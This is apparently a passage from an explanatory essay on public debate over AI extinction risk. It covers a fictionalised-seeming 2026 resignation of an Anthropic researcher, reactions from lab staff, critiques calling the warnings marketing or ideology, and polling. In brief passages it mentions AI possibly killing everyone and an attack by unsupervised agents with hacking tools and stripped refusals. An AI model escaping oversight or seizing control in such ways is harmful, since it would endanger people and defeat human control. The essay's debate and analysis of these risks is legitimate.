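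Many researchers go to the other extreme and qualify everything. In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris wrote in a long, carefully worded post that there was maybe a 20% chance of AI ending normal life within a year. Wennerberg reports that Joe Bernstein of the *New York Times* wondered about the "theory of mind" of someone who expects an apocalypse and responds like that. Wennerberg answers that researchers see staying calm as part of taking the danger seriously. Most people would expect to be frantic, so they take the calm as a sign that the speaker doesn't really believe the warning.

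Researchers' calm when they discuss doom is weak evidence that they don't believe in it. Oncologists also discuss survival rates calmly, and people don't doubt their sincerity. But oncologists are not usually talking about their own deaths and those of everyone in the room, so it is understandable that people find the researchers' manner odd.

Company leaders tend to be milder still. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience in Oxford in May 2026 that there were plausible scenarios with "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV. "Non-zero" could mean one in a billion or one in two. At the other end of the range, the protest group Stop AI has posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", and some of its members were arrested after chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg remarks that nobody would doubt their sincerity.

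### Doomers and accelerationists

Opponents use "doomer" to suggest that someone is gloomy by temperament or part of a cult. Some advocates have adopted the word anyway, as Liron Shapira did when he named his podcast *Doom Debates*. Others object that it makes them sound resigned to a disaster they are trying to prevent.

An accelerationist wants AI development to go faster. The best-known group, which appeared online in 2022, calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who puts his P(doom) at zero, made a similar case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Accelerationists sometimes call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

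Neither label suits Amodei, who warns of catastrophe while building the technology, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject both panic and haste. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing but worries about attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. He complains that people who believe in AI's risks without fearing extinction now have only "a very narrow path".

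### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program), according to NDTV. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that he also suggested a possible remedy, a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for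 the pressure they were under, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose words that "sound sensible" for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

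Colleagues confirmed Coxon's claim about private conversations, a kind of claim outsiders usually can't check. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three men. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

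People at other companies also spoke out. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Alex Turner, first author of the power-seeking theorem, said he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Zeteo, a left-wing news site, collected nine such statements and asked the people who wrote them why they hadn't spoken sooner.

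According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also largely sided with Coxon, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with him more than he disagreed. Amodei had published an essay the day before calling for developers to pace frontier AI development. Paddo observes that the two agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon wanted the decision taken out of private hands, while Amodei's plan let Anthropic set its own pace with outside evaluators watching.

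### How far it travelled, and why

By 13 September, X had counted 169 million views and about 790,000 likes on Coxon's first post. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several, so these figures don't show how many people read each post. Coxon's post still drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

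Politicians responded within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries that week for "cast-iron guarantees" about AI safety, as Fortune (2026) reported.

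Paddo thinks the thread spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. That must have helped, but more than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July with much less effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points instead to anger about data centres. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, after Leike's resignation and around the time of Sharma's. By September, polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area. People who already resented the industry over electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of it. Lambert also cites the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had made AI seem more powerful and less under control.

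Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

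Some critics saw a co-ordinated campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert thinks Coxon probably asked safety groups for help in advance, which is normal for anyone who wants to make a public point when leaving a job. Lambert also thinks nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far. Such co-ordination explains the thread's spread in the first hour much better than its spread over the following week.

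Other critics attacked Coxon's credentials. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised by such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, after a longer spell at OpenAI. He was not a safety specialist, so his opinion about extinction deserves only modest weight. But he was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and they backed him up.

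### Complaints about tone

Hubinger's exclamation mark annoyed people who otherwise agreed on little. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had announced possible human extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid". Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, was furious. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes the posts as an admission by employees of an American company that they are building a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping.

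Axios attributed the misunderstanding to dialect. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but outsiders compare it with the risks they accept from a plane or a medicine. If Boeing's head of safety announced a 10% chance of catastrophe from the next generation of aircraft, nobody would take it as a philosophical remark. The public's reaction is understandable, because Hubinger posted the estimate without saying how uncertain it was.

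As the warning spread, the press made it blunter. In *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), TMZ promised readers "just how much time we have left", which presented a possible extinction as a certain one. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI, complained that such posts leave the public anxious and with no idea what to do. Nathan Hamiel, who writes the technology blog Perilous Tech, called the message "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026).

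Advocates have the opposite complaint. Coxon complained that people in charge sound too reasonable in public, and others have accused Anthropic of mentioning a danger to the whole world in the tone of a product announcement. These complaints conflict. Speakers seem unstable if they sound frightened, insincere if they sound calm, and evasive if they hedge.

Vague wording is easier to fix. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026), a researcher who blogs at Digifesto, criticizes Marks's use of the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks what could be as bad as extinction. He treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is too loose a term to identify the hazard. Existential-risk scholars have answers to his question, such as permanent tyranny, but most of Marks's readers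 would not have known them.

Newport thinks the worry is really about one kind of system, an agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks, and that runs for days without supervision on a model stripped of its usual refusals. He wants companies to stop building these agents and believes they would lose almost no revenue. His description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it fits Hubinger's concern less well, because Hubinger was talking about future superintelligence, and companies do want to sell agents that can work alone for long periods.

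### Is it marketing?

Warning that a product might conquer the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. The timing of the warnings in September looked suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics also suspect the companies of inviting regulation that only they could afford to comply with.

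There is strong evidence that the people giving these warnings believe them. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, when there was no AI product to sell. Goedecke is not defending his own side, since he finds the idea of extinction too silly to believe. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

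The companies' own statements don't look like part of a fear campaign either. While Hubinger was writing that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", the kind of reassurance a firm normally gives before selling shares.

A weaker version of the charge is still plausible. Sincere employees can be useful to their employer, and a company may tolerate or encourage warnings that make it seem both powerful and conscientious. As paddo argues, Amodei's agreement with Coxon demanded little of Anthropic because it committed the company to none of what Coxon had asked for. Nobody has shown whether the warnings raised or lowered Anthropic's value. If they raised it, that would be a reason to look harder at what the company does, but it wouldn't change the size of the danger.

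### Does it distract from present harms?

After the 2023 extinction statement, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that a superintelligence could conceivably cause extinction but consider it very unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they think it would have reason to keep people alive. They also expect full automation of mining, shipping and manufacturing to take a long time, with each step giving people a chance to intervene.

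They argue that because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can study only so many problems, calling extinction a global priority would distract from harms that are already happening, taking time and money from work on surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and biased decisions. They add that rules written for one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete.

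Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

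This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, and grant-makers, who have limited money. Reading a few headlines is also milder exposure than a week like the one in September. A proper test of the scarcity argument would compare the bills, hearings and research budgets for each kind of harm before and after extinction became a political subject.

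In September, the extinction warning and concern about AI's other problems seem to have drawn attention to each other. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about data centres helped the warning spread. The warning also prompted people who rejected it to write about other problems. The software developer Armin Ronacher doesn't expect AI to cause extinction but worries about what it does to people now. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) argues that a few American companies are training models on public material and selling the benefits back to the public. Lambert fears that accelerationists will use talk of extinction to dismiss all safety work, a risk that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't address.

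### Is it an ideology, or a closed circle?

The best-known version of this criticism is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to technology transforming or replacing human beings, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build AGI. They also argue that those who promise utopia and those who fear extinction share the same assumptions.

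This account of the movement's origins is partly right. Yudkowsky posted his paperclip message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, and effective altruists have funded much of the field. Newport similarly attributes the companies' behaviour to an ideology of "technological salvation", a phrase he takes from the writer Adam Becker. Lambert, who knows many people at the labs, says they work with a "religious energy" and that living among colleagues who think alike distorts their view of technical progress.

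James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying to an earlier version of the TESCREAL idea in 2023, objected that it lumps together movements with very different politics and resembles a conspiracy theory. The idea is also meant to explain both why companies race to build superintelligence and why MIRI campaigns to ban it, so it can't be used to predict which of these a believer will support. And an argument can be sound even if its origins are disreputable. Gebru and Torres have a stronger point that doesn't depend on origins. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and shouldn't do, and that developers should build tools with a defined purpose instead. Many people who fear extinction would agree.

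The charge that the AI safety community is a closed circle is easier to investigate. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another, so the same network recruits people, supplies their concepts and judges their work. The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts is a small example, because its funder's staff helped choose the concerned experts.

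A field like this can still be right, but people outside the circle provide better evidence. Hinton and Bengio are examples, as are the AI Impacts respondents, who gave a median of 5% despite having thought little about the subject. These people don't share the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe, though by 2023 most of them had probably heard the circle's arguments. Their answers make it hard to treat the concern as purely a product of the circle, but they don't support the figures above 90% that are common near its centre.

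### What the public believes

Fear of extinction is fairly new. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for what a society assumes about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and how soon it might come.

Recent polls suggest that Americans are now anxious about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling partnership AP-NORC, reported that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought AI was developing too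 slowly. Polls from a single month can't show how much of this anxiety Coxon's thread caused.

The poll question behind the 73% asked how concerned Americans were about something that could happen, so the figure is neither a P(doom) nor the share of Americans who expect to die. A person who puts the risk at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who had never thought about it before the poll.

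Quinnipiac's figure for concern about human survival also doesn't show how much that danger matters to people compared with other worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, a slightly larger share, 77%, were worried about data centres raising electricity prices, though few people would say that a higher bill is worse than extinction. When a pollster asks about one worry at a time, respondents can agree to all of them. Asking them to choose between worries, or to say what they would give up to reduce each danger, would reveal more about their priorities. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to this by asking the same people about both existential and immediate harms, and respondents were much more concerned about the immediate ones.
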